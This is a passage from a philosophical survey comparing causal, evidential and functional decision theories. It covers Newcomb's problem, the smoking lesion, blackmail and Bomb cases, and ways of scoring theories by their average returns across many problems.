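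A more promising change, which they also discuss, drops the assumption that the buyer has exact probabilities. He could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. If box 1 is probably empty on one of them and box 2 is probably empty on another, he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing dominates there. The same rule recommends Death's coin if he has no idea where Death is. Borchert (2023) takes a similar approach to the Frustrater and thinks the considerations extend to Ahmed's cases and the seller's. The approach works less well for a buyer who knows his own habits. If he is confident that he always chooses box 1, he should be confident that box 2 is full, and then he should buy box 2 even under the cautious rule.

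In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) thinks the appeal of the Frustrater's envelope comes from risk aversion. He uses a theory from Lara Buchak in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In his example, the agent squares that chance. With a 90% accurate predictor, she finishes deliberating with about an 85% probability of taking the envelope.

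The same degree of caution helps the buyer much less. Buying a box is worth 3P² − 1 dollars to him, where P is his probability that it is full, so he is indifferent when P is about 58%. If the seller's errors are evenly split, the buyer reaches that point when he is only about 5% likely to decline. Solomon also accepts that risk aversion doesn't help with Death's coin, because the man may die whichever option he takes.

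### Denying that the loss shows irrationality

A causal theorist can also accept the loss. Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker until the last moment, the gadget helps. If he made his prediction when the kicker stepped onto the pitch and has since closed his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would only leave a scar. The coin is equally useless against Death, who has also already made his prediction.

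But people who use the gadget would still score half the time against the second goalkeeper, while other kickers score once in a hundred shots. So the comparison repeats the dispute about the coin. Lu adds that a rational agent only has to make the best of the options she has. This is the opportunity defence again, and it is weak here because the coin was one of those options.

Solomon defends being indifferent between choosing a city and using a free coin to decide. In his view, Death is already either in the city the man would choose or in the other one, so the coin is as likely to raise his chance of dying as to lower it. But in Ahmed's story, everyone who refuses the coin goes to the city where Death is, so using it would not have made any of them worse off.

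He also replies more generally that an argument based on what people who take a box can expect to earn relies on evidential probabilities, which causal theorists reject. This answers the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers well. It works less well against the seller, because buyers still lose when the contents of the boxes are held fixed. To defend the purchase, a causal theorist has to say that a buyer may act on his earlier probabilities even though he will think the box a bad buy as soon as he has paid for it. Those who think a buyer should use all his information before choosing can't say this.

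It is more convincing to deny that losing the 20 cents shows irrationality. Spencer, who rejects CDT, doesn't think that a certain loss over several choices proves irrationality. In a version of Ahmed's insurance problem, CDT can lead an agent to take a pair of options that costs her $15 for certain when another pair would have gained her $25. He regards both choices as rational, because her earlier and later selves have different beliefs and so rank the pairs differently, like two players in a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer's two selves have no such conflict. If he thinks each box equally likely to be full, the causal formula gives the plan of refusing Monday's offer and then buying a box the same value, 50 cents, on both days. Yet paying the 20 cents is sensible for someone who knows he will buy. The mistake lies in how he is disposed to choose at the second stage, as Spencer says of the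 agent in the two rooms.

Accepting that the purchase is a mistake doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing. Spencer and Wells defend a dominated option in their button problem but still favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

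## Comparing acts or comparing whole theories

Causal theorists advise anyone who can become a one-boxer before the prediction to do so, and to take both boxes after it. An average return can bear on either piece of advice, depending on whether we compare people who follow different decision theories or people who perform different acts. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mostly about which comparison to make.

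### Decision problems as experiments

Greene treats a decision problem as an imaginary experiment, modelled on a drug trial. A pharmacist varies the treatment, controls for other factors and records what happens to the patients. A decision theorist can vary either what agents do or which theory they use to decide, and record how much they end up with.

This reverses the usual order of argument, in which decision theorists derive a theory from axioms and then apply it to cases. Greene would first find out what does well. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so players who rely on it choose at random and match half the time. But a large majority of people say heads, and if 80% do, two players match 68%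 of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is a rational one, whatever its justification.

Greene describes three experiments for Newcomb's problem, the first two of which vary acts. In the first, the experimenter controls for everything the act doesn't cause, and in the second, only for things the act gives no evidence about. These match the causal and evidential ways of grouping instances, respectively, and each gives the same verdict as the grouping it matches.

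In the third experiment, the agents receive different theories before the predictor examines them. Agents whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get the million in both versions, because the predictor can foresee what their theory will lead them to do.

| What the experimenter varies | What happens to the prediction | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | The experimenter controls it | Both boxes | Both boxes |
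| Acts | The experimenter controls it only if the act is no evidence about it | One box | Both boxes |
| Decision theories | It responds to the agent's theory | One box | One box |

The third experiment doesn't rely on evidential probabilities. A theory can cause a prediction even though the later act can't, so someone who cares only about causes can still favour a theory that recommends one box. Greene thinks people have this in mind when they defend leaving a visible $1,000 behind.

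The experiment has to start when the agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says that varying theories in such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her way of deciding. This limits the support his method gives to one-boxing. With the forecast fixed, an agent who adopted a two-boxing theory would end up $1,000 richer than if she had adopted a one-boxing theory. That would be true even if one-boxers were far richer on average because the predictor had based its forecasts on something that also inclines people to take one box.

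Varying theories also clearly favours buying Death's coin. Greene finds the result of varying acts less clear, because going to Aleppo after looking at the coin seems to have the same effects as going there without it, except that it costs a dollar.

### The smoking lesion

Greene's method also has to deal with cases in which a choice is evidence of something bad but nobody has predicted the choice. The standard example is the smoking lesion. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of its carriers a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself doesn't affect the risk of cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

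Suppose that 100 people in a group of 200 have the lesion, and that 90 of them smoke, as do ten of the other 100. The averages are:

| | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| As people now choose | $109,000 | $892,000 |
| If everyone made the same choice | $501,000 | $500,000 |

Non-smokers are $783,000 ahead in the first row, but nobody could gain by giving up smoking, so most decision theorists think the agent should smoke. EDT seems to advise against it. Evidentialists often answer with the "tickle defence", on which her craving already gives her the evidence that smoking would, just as the would-be academic's liking for scholarship did in the earlier case. Greene leaves open whether any version of this defence works. If none does, his second experiment favours not smoking.

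The first and third experiments both favour smoking, since neither the agent's act nor her theory affects the lesion. Varying theories therefore supports both taking one box and smoking, a combination that neither standard theory recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept this combination, although Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently do both.

To show that the problems differ, they imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments. She would accept a commitment to take only one box if it were offered before the prediction, but she would refuse a commitment not to smoke, because it wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. So CDT itself treats the predictor and the lesion differently if the agent can apply the theory early enough.

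### From useful plans to decision functions

The idea of judging acts by the plan or disposition behind them is older than Greene's experiments. In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect its choices to yield at least as much utility as those of any alternative disposition, and that it is rational to act on such a disposition. Greene restates this as the claim that if following a plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should now do what the plan requires. But Gauthier doesn't specify the time, which matters because a one-boxing plan is best before the prediction and a two-boxing plan is best after it.

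Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", from 1990, judges her options from the time when she actually made a resolution. If she resolved before the prediction to take one box, she takes one. But in the usual story the agent first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her, so she has made no resolution and McClennen's theory advises her to take both.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, removes the need for an actual resolution. He thinks that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, this is at first sight a reason to prefer the first. His cohesive decision theory ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A strategy S has the value

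CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w).

Here w is a possible world, iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave it, and ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that she follows S. The colon allows either an evidential or a causal reading of that supposition. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem.

One of Meacham's examples shows that comparing acts and comparing whole theories can give different answers even without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth one unit of utility to her, but she will lose ten units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting the next one makes her slightly better off, so under both EDT and CDT she should accept every piece.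 She then ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. Cohesive decision theory allows her to stop after finitely many.

Greene objects that neither reading of the colon gives Meacham what he needs. On the evidential reading, the best strategy includes not smoking in the lesion problem. On the causal reading, an agent who goes back to her initial probabilities has to set aside all her evidence, including her evidence about whether the prediction has already been made. Let r be her probability that the prediction hasn't been made yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy raises her chance of the million by r and costs her $1,000, so it is better only if r is above 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence could assign a definite probability to what the date is.

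Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids the question of dates. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function, and they compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators. If both calculators work properly, both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Likewise, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent will reach the same answer she does. So when she imagines taking one box, she also imagines that the predictor expected this and filled the box. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she imagines the same risk of cancer whether she smokes or not.

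The same reasoning covers exact copies of an agent. Suppose two people who reason identically are in separate rooms, and each must choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT both defect, since defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. Under FDT both cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000.

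Yudkowsky and Soares say their primary case for FDT is that it performs better than its rivals in a range of problems, where performance means the average utility they expect agents to get if they face a problem repeatedly. Their argument therefore depends on comparing whole theories, but Greene's kind of experiment would not always support it. FDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor modelled the agent and died before she was born. She can't have caused that forecast by adopting FDT. To credit her theory with the million, we have to suppose that the decision function itself had a different output, which no experimenter could bring about.

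It is also unclear what would follow from such a supposition. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the supposition is mathematically false, and that in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood. One could then conclude both that the box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would be full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out these dependencies.

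MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that a predictor may not need to model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could base its predictions on nationality. On the most natural reading, FDT then treats the link between choice and prediction like the link between smoking and cancer, and recommends taking both boxes, even though one-boxers would still be richer on average.

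### If everyone followed the same theory

Sjölander gives a formula for comparing theories that makes clear why it matters how the predictor works. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory to promote. The measure is

E(U(d)),

where U(d) is the utility a person would get if her decision theory were set to d, and E is the average over the population.

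He assumes, first, that followers of each theory have a correct model of the quantity they are meant to maximise. For EDT, this is the average utility of the people who in fact choose each act. For CDT, as he defines it, this is what average utility would be if everyone were made to perform that act. Second, he assumes that a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to, so U(a, d) = U(a) for every act a and theory d.

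Given the first assumption, all followers of EDT perform the same act, and so do all followers of CDT, because each theory uses averages for the whole population and its followers know them. Given the second, the score of such a theory is simply the average utility if everyone performed the act it recommends. CDT recommends the act for which that average is highest. No theory that leads everyone to the same act can therefore score higher, and in particular

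E(U(CDT)) ≥ E(U(EDT)).

Both assumptions can hold in the smoking lesion problem. CDT scores $501,000 there, and EDT, without the tickle defence, scores $500,000 (second row of the table above).

A theory that lets people act differently may do better still. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be worse off. Under Sjölander's version of CDT, everyone smokes, because that is best on average. He proposes a "personal decision theory", under which each person maximises her own expected utility. He proves that no theory scores higher if both assumptions hold. Many causal theorists would say CDT already works this way, since they define it by the agent's beliefs about what her own act would cause. Both versions recommend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the difference doesn't matter there.

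Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. A person's decision theory may show in her eye movements, body language or neural activity, and the predictor may respond to these. The theory then affects the contents of the opaque box without doing so through her act. If x is the small prize and z the large one, the score of a theory is

E(U(d)) = x · P(two-boxing under d) + z · (1 − P(two-box prediction under d)).

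The first probability is 1 for CDT and, if the predictor is accurate enough, 0 for EDT. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains x from the transparent box and loses zΔ from the opaque one, so it has the higher score only if

Δ < x/z.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001. CDT therefore has the higher average return only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points.

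The gap formula for one-boxers' lead over two-boxers also contains 0.001, but it compares people who already choose differently, while Δ is the effect of changing people's theory. MacAskill's nationality example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 90 of 100 Scots and ten of 100 English people take one box, and the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. One-boxers then have full boxes 90% of the time and two-boxers 10% of the time, just as they would with a predictor who detects people's theories with 90% accuracy.

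| | Predictor goes by nationality | Predictor detects the theory |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers' present lead | $799,000 | $799,000 |
| Average if everyone followed EDT | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Average if everyone followed CDT | $501,000 | $101,000 |

The present lead is the same in both columns, so it can't show which theory the policy-maker should promote.

The first column assumes that people know how one-boxers and two-boxers have done but not that the predictor goes by nationality. A Scot who knew how the predictor worked would already expect a full box, so she would take both if she followed EDT. Even with that assumption, the people who now follow EDT rely on averages that went out of date when everyone's theory changed. They expect $900,000 from one box and get $500,000. Sjölander admits that there is "a touch of circularity" in assuming that EDT's followers have a correct model of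 a correlation that their own choices help to create. He replies that the model comes first and the choices may then confirm it, but with this predictor they don't.

Sjölander also notes that a theory that leaves the choice partly to chance could beat both. For example, if the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely, people who take both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million and average $1,000,490. Nozick's rule about random choosers would prevent this.

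Causal and evidential theorists can both accept this measure for the policy-maker's question. His decision to promote a theory is normally evidence about the predictions only if it affects them, so EDT and CDT should give him the same advice. A two-boxer can agree that the policy-maker should promote EDT when the predictor detects which theory agents follow. But an agent already facing the boxes isn't choosing what to promote, and she may still think it rational to take both.

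### When a useful disposition leads to a bad act

Comparing theories therefore bears on her choice only if we also accept that an act is rational if the best theory recommends it. Greene accepts this claim when the experiment varies theories. He argues that weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, and that it would be odd to count rationality as another hindrance. The main objection is that a disposition can be worth having and still lead to a terrible act.

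Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that makes the objection easy to state. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. Only the payment can stop the program, so she runs it only on people she expects to pay. Once her blackmail letter arrives, EDT and CDT recommend paying, while FDT recommends refusing. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from nine out of every 10,000 people who would refuse.

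| | Number who get the letter | Loss for each of them | Average loss for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people who would pay | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 people who would refuse | 9 | $1,000,000 | $900 |

Being disposed to refuse saves $100 on average. But each of the nine people who get the letter and refuse loses $999,000 more than if they had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these people should refuse even knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If her error rate rose above one in 1,000, FDT would recommend paying.

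Derek Parfit had raised this kind of objection against Gauthier. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a variation in which Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow himself and Joe up unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe complies, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and everyone can see this too. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and they both die. Chappell thinks taking the pill was sensible and ignoring the last threat was disastrously foolish.

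One reply is that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. Yudkowsky (2008) makes this reply in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, responding to a dialogue by James Joyce in which Rachel, a two-boxer, admits she wishes she were more like Irene, a one-boxer. Joyce says Rachel wants Irene's options but does not approve of her choice. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor rewards people only for what they will choose, whatever their reasons, so Rachel should make the choice she envies.

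Chappell points out that Rachel would most like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her and then unexpectedly take both boxes, so she doesn't envy Irene's choice to take one box. That seems right about what Rachel wants. Yudkowsky could reply that an accurate predictor makes this combination nearly impossible, but it doesn't follow that taking one box is the part worth having.

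MacAskill's "Bomb" is a harder case for FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who died long ago put it there because she expected the agent to take Right, and left a note explaining this. If she had expected the agent to take Left, she would have put no bomb there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking Left, although the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill objects that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

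In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski defends taking Left. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge their policies by the probabilities in that account. By those probabilities, people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, and they save $100. Their policy is better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill finds it hard to see why an agent facing the bomb should care how she does in possible worlds she knows are not her own. Both are right about the figures they use, but that doesn't settle which figures should guide her.

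MacAskill also worries that judging by earlier probabilities means ignoring what one has learned. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski gives a good answer, that the best policy by her earlier probabilities was to choose whichever she turned out to like. Meacham defends cohesive decision theory in a similar way, since its strategies assign acts to problems partly by what the agent then believes. Although evidence can still change what she does, it doesn't change how she ranks the strategies, and the verdict in Bomb depends on that ranking.

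MacAskill thinks the dispute mixes up two questions. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and needs rules of thumb. Similarly, CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, while the argument from FDT's performance is about which procedure gives better results when used. He suggests applying CDT separately to acts and to dispositions. It can then be right to have become a one-boxer and still wrong to take one box. Greene would answer that this leaves rational agents worse off, but he grants that anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that result.

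People still disagree about which question decision theory is meant to answer. According to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A critic replies that this wins the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) keeps the recommendations of theories like FDT but explains them as "cooperating with your past self", which may make refusing to pay a blackmailer sound less strange. This explanation works best for someone who actually made a plan. Like McClennen's theory, it is less useful to an agent whose past self had never heard of the predictor.

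Agents can get the benefits of a useful disposition in other ways. Schwarz notes that someone who binds herself to one-boxing in effect carries out the plan later without making a decision, so her success doesn't show that one-boxing would have been a rational decision. He also suggests changing what agents care about. A follower of CDT who is too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own will cooperate. An engineer building successful agents might therefore use CDT and give them different desires.

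Schwarz also doubts that FDT would always win a comparison of whole theories. In one of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he has a worse life than he would have had under CDT. A policy-maker who could change only the man's theory should choose CDT for him. If the change also applied to his father, the man might not exist, and he would then have no utility to include in the average.

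## Combining results from many problems

A policy-maker who picks one decision theory for everybody has to consider all the problems people will face. With a 90% accurate predictor, EDT leads CDT by $799,000 in Newcomb's problem. It trails by $2,000 in Newcomb Coin Toss, where an evidentialist pays to avoid seeing a light. To say which theory does better overall, the policy-maker must decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each.

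### Which problems to admit

Without some restriction, anyone can make any theory lose by inventing a hostile predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take the option that comes first alphabetically. They choose badly in most problems, but they get rich if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. In Schwarz's dinner, guests who endorse CDT likewise get the better menu.

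Greene therefore sets three conditions for a fair test of a theory:

- The agents' beliefs match the objective chances.
- The agents have as much time and ability to calculate as they need.
- The rewards and punishments do not essentially depend on which theory an agent uses.

He compares a demon who kills followers of CDT to someone who poisons all the patients taking a flu drug. Those patients would do worse than patients on a placebo, but we would learn nothing from this about how well the drug treats flu.

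Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agents' beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what they do in the dilemma at hand. This is a little stricter than Greene's third condition. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Greene's wording seems to allow this case, because she pays people for a choice rather than a theory. CDT would then earn $1,000,000 more than EDT, which is more than it loses to EDT in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude the case because she pays for behaviour in a different problem.

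Newcomb's problem passes both tests if the predictor really forecasts choices. The payoffs don't always show whether she does, because a predictor who simply paid followers of EDT would usually pay the same people. But the two kinds of predictor would treat a follower of CDT differently if he knew that the $1,000 was stolen and wanted no part of it. CDT itself would then advise him to take only the opaque box, so a predictor who forecasts choices would fill it, while one who pays by theory would leave it empty.

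Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss also meets this condition. A fair coin determines what is in the box, and the light depends on the coin and on a forecast of whether the agent will buy. Weatherson's signalling game meets it too, because Demon responds to what Chooser would do on heads and on tails, whatever her reasons. An evidentialist who wants to exclude these problems needs a further condition.

*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* objects that Wells's agents expect different things of themselves at the second stage. But both expectations are correct, since the evidentialist would buy the box if she saw the light. Greene's first condition therefore doesn't exclude the case. As Weatherson objected, requiring all agents to have the same beliefs about what they will do would exclude Newcomb's problem as well.

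She might do better to read "the dilemma at hand" narrowly, so that each choice counts as a separate dilemma. The signalling game would then fail the test, because what Chooser can expect on heads depends on what she would have done on tails. Newcomb Coin Toss would also fail, because the value of looking at the light depends on what the agent does afterwards. The standard Newcomb problem would pass, because it involves only one choice. But the same reading would exclude buying a train ticket, whose value depends on whether the buyer later boards the train, and a decision theory should be able to advise people about that.

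Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In their example, Fiona follows functional decision theory (FDT), and someone punishes every agent who acts as a copy of Fiona does. The punishment depends only on acts, but Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Intuitively, we should compare her result with that of a CDT follower who is punished for acting as his own copy does. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to convert every unfair problem into a matching one for another theory. Newcomb's problem needs no conversion, because the predictor makes a separate forecast for each agent.

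Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people for using the rival. But they note that such a problem doesn't provide a general way to make an agent lose money she could have kept by walking away. The seller in their own example makes followers of CDT lose money in this way, since they buy a box when they could decline. If only voluntary losses of this kind counted, the score would exclude both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb Coin Toss, because neither involves turning down a chance to leave without risking a loss. That seems too strict for a general comparison, although such losses are especially hard to excuse.

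### How common each problem is

Suppose the policy-maker admits only Newcomb's problem and Newcomb Coin Toss, and scores each theory by its average dollars. If people face Newcomb Coin Toss k times for every time they face Newcomb's problem, EDT's total lead per Newcomb problem is

$799,000 − $2,000 × k.

This is zero when k is 399.5, so EDT stays ahead unless more than about 99.75% of the problems are Newcomb Coin Tosses. If the policy-maker counts only how many problems each theory wins, CDT leads whenever Newcomb Coin Toss is the more common of the two.

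The figure of 399.5 depends on details that don't affect either theory's advice. It assumes a 90% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem, but Newcomb Coin Toss needs one that is right at least about 97% of the time. If the same 99% accurate predictor ran both, EDT's lead in Newcomb's problem would be $979,000 and the figure would be 489.5. If Newcomb's boxes instead held $10 and $10,000 rather than $1,000 and $1,000,000, the figure would be about four. Nozick could have used either pair of amounts. Unless the amounts reflect what people actually stand to gain, the average depends partly on an arbitrary choice of payoffs.

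Yudkowsky and Soares add up results in a pair of problems where the weights matter less. They imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and they expect the one who takes one box and smokes to do best. With the figures used earlier for the two problems, and no tickle defence for EDT, the totals are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
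| FDT | $900,000 | $501,000 | $1,401,000 |
| EDT | $900,000 | $500,000 | $1,400,000 |
| CDT | $101,000 | $501,000 | $602,000 |

FDT ranks first in any mixture that includes both problems. The order of EDT and CDT depends on the mixture, and CDT ranks above EDT if the lesion problem is more than 799 times as common as the other problem.

They also use the pair to answer the claim that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrationality. That claim may explain the success of a theory that does badly on other problems, as EDT does with the lesion and alphabetical decision theory does almost everywhere. But they think it begs the question against a theory that doesn't do badly elsewhere. A causal theorist can reply that FDT does badly elsewhere too, because it tells people to refuse a blackmailer who has already sent the letter and to take the box with a visible bomb in it. The table doesn't include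 these objections because they concern FDT's advice, not its average return.

### Five ways to keep score

With the signalling game and the seller's boxes added, each side has two wins. Followers of different versions of CDT get different results in the signalling game, so the table uses Gallow's rule. It also treats a unit of utility as a dollar.

| | EDT | Gallow's rule | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
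| Newcomb's problem | $900,000 | $101,000 | EDT, by $799,000 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | −$1,000 | $1,000 | Gallow's rule, by $2,000 |
| Signalling game | $42 | $127 | Gallow's rule, by $85 |
| Seller's boxes | $0 | −$0.25 | EDT, by $0.25 |

With the four problems weighted equally, the overall result depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | EDT | Gallow's rule | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dollars | $224,761 | $25,532 | EDT |
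| Average after rescaling each problem from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.33 | EDT |
| Problems won | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Lowest average in any problem | −$1,000 | −$0.25 | Gallow's rule |
| At least as good in every problem | No | No | Neither |

Averaging dollars across problems makes sense if a dollar matters equally in every problem and the weights match how often people face each one. Here Newcomb's problem accounts for 99.7% of the combined size of the four gaps, so the other three hardly affect the result. Greene would score theories for people with limited time and ability by a weighted average over a set of problems, but he doesn't say where the weights should come from.

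Rescaling limits the influence of large sums. In the table, the lowest possible payoff in each problem counts as 0 and the highest as 1. For Newcomb Coin Toss, these are a loss of $9,000, for someone who pays the fee and then buys an invoice, and a gain of $6,000. CDT's $2,000 lead is then worth 0.13, compared with 0.80 for EDT's lead in Newcomb's problem, so the two theories tie when there are about six Newcomb Coin Tosses for every Newcomb's problem, instead of 399.5. Rescaling treats the whole range of payoffs as equally important in every problem, which makes the score sensitive to options that nobody would take. If agents in Newcomb Coin Toss could also throw away $94,000, CDT's lead there would shrink to 0.02, and the theories would tie at about forty to one.

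Counting wins ignores the size of the gaps, but the totals still depend on what counts as one problem. In the signalling game, EDT wins if the payoff x is below 60 and Gallow's rule wins if it is above. If each whole-number value of x from 1 to 400 is a separate problem, EDT wins 59 and Gallow's rule wins 340, even though listing them separately adds no information about either theory.

With three or more theories, a count of wins can also depend on who else is competing. A common score is the mean win rate, the share of rivals a competitor beats, averaged over the problems, with a tie worth half a win. According to *fev-bench* (2025), which introduces a set of forecasting tasks, this always gives the same order as average rank. EDT and CDT tie on it if the only problems are Newcomb's problem and Newcomb Coin Toss. Now add the follower of EDT who doesn't foresee her second choice. She gets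 $900,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $2,000 in Newcomb Coin Toss, which gives EDT another rival to beat:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb Coin Toss | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective follower of EDT | 0.75 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Follower of CDT | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Follower of EDT without foresight | 0.75 | 0 | 37.5% |

EDT is now ahead of CDT, although neither of them has earned a dollar more.

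Judging each theory by its lowest average would suit someone who expected an enemy to choose the problem. This test needs no weights, but its result depends on what counts as zero. If everyone had to pay $200,000 to enter Newcomb's problem, neither theory's recommendations would change, but followers of Gallow's rule would average −$99,000 there, and EDT would have the higher lowest average. A cautious policy-maker could instead compare the most that each theory ever falls behind the other. This is $2,000 for EDT and $799,000 for Gallow's rule, so this test favours EDT with or without the fee.

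The last rule in the table ranks one theory above another if it dominates over the whole set, meaning that it does at least as well in every problem and better in at least one. This rule is the hardest to dispute because it needs no weights and no comparison of sums between problems. But Weatherson thinks that, for almost any two theories, some cases favour each, so the rule will seldom rank them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can dominate all others over every possible problem. They hope that one does over the fair problems, and they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They still lack a definition of fairness, though, and the strength of this result depends on it.

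### A theory made of exceptions

A theory can also outperform its rivals on a fixed set of problems by combining their best answers. For example, a rule could follow CDT except in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box. Its followers would average $900,000 in Newcomb's problem and gain $1,000 in Newcomb Coin Toss, so it dominates EDT and CDT on that pair. With a few more exceptions, it would do at least as well as both on any finite list of problems.

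Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could outperform EDT and CDT by switching between them, and they take this as a reason to doubt both. They want one simple rule that gives good results without being adjusted for each problem. That is reasonable, because a list of exceptions is no help with a problem that isn't on it. But it means judging theories by their simplicity as well as their return. A causal theorist may then ask why simplicity should count when the intuition that choices should be judged by their effects does not.

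Greene might avoid combining scores. In his formulation, the rational act is one recommended by a theory that does best in the experimental version of the problem being studied, so the best theory can differ from problem to problem. He then wouldn't have to choose weights, but he also couldn't use a theory's success in Newcomb's problem as evidence about what to do in other problems.

### When exploitable people attract exploiters

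So far, everyone has faced the same mixture of problems. In practice, the mixture can depend on how people choose. If d is a person's way of choosing, her total return is

Σ nᵢ(d) × rᵢ(d),

where nᵢ(d) is the number of times she faces problem i and rᵢ(d) is her average return each time. A comparison with fixed weights assumes that nᵢ is the same for everybody.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that other people can profit by offering the seller's boxes to someone who follows CDT, which gives them a reason to make the offer often. By contrast, someone might think that one-boxing is rational but keep following CDT because Newcomb's problem is so unlikely to come up that the expected loss is negligible. A CDT buyer who receives one of the seller's offers a year by chance loses 25 cents a year on average. If sellers discover that he always buys and make him 10,000 offers, he loses $2,500 on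 average. His average return per offer is still −25 cents, so a table of averages would not show the change.

The profits also indicate which problems people are likely to set up. If the host pays what the agents win and keeps what they lose, the host's average gain from each agent is:

| Problem | From a follower of EDT | From a follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | −$900,000 | −$101,000 |
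| Newcomb Coin Toss | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Seller's boxes | $0 | $0.25 |

Nobody would run Newcomb's problem for profit, so the $799,000 that dominated the average would matter much less in a world of profit-seeking hosts. Newcomb Coin Toss would make money if the host could find evidentialists, but a reflective evidentialist would expect to lose $1,000 and would leave before the first stage if she were free to. The host would also need a predictor who is nearly always right. The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, and her customers buy even though they are free to leave. She can also raise the stakes. If she charges $4,000 a box and puts $12,000 in each box she fills, buyers lose $1,000 on average. Exploiters would therefore probably find it easier to make money from followers of CDT.

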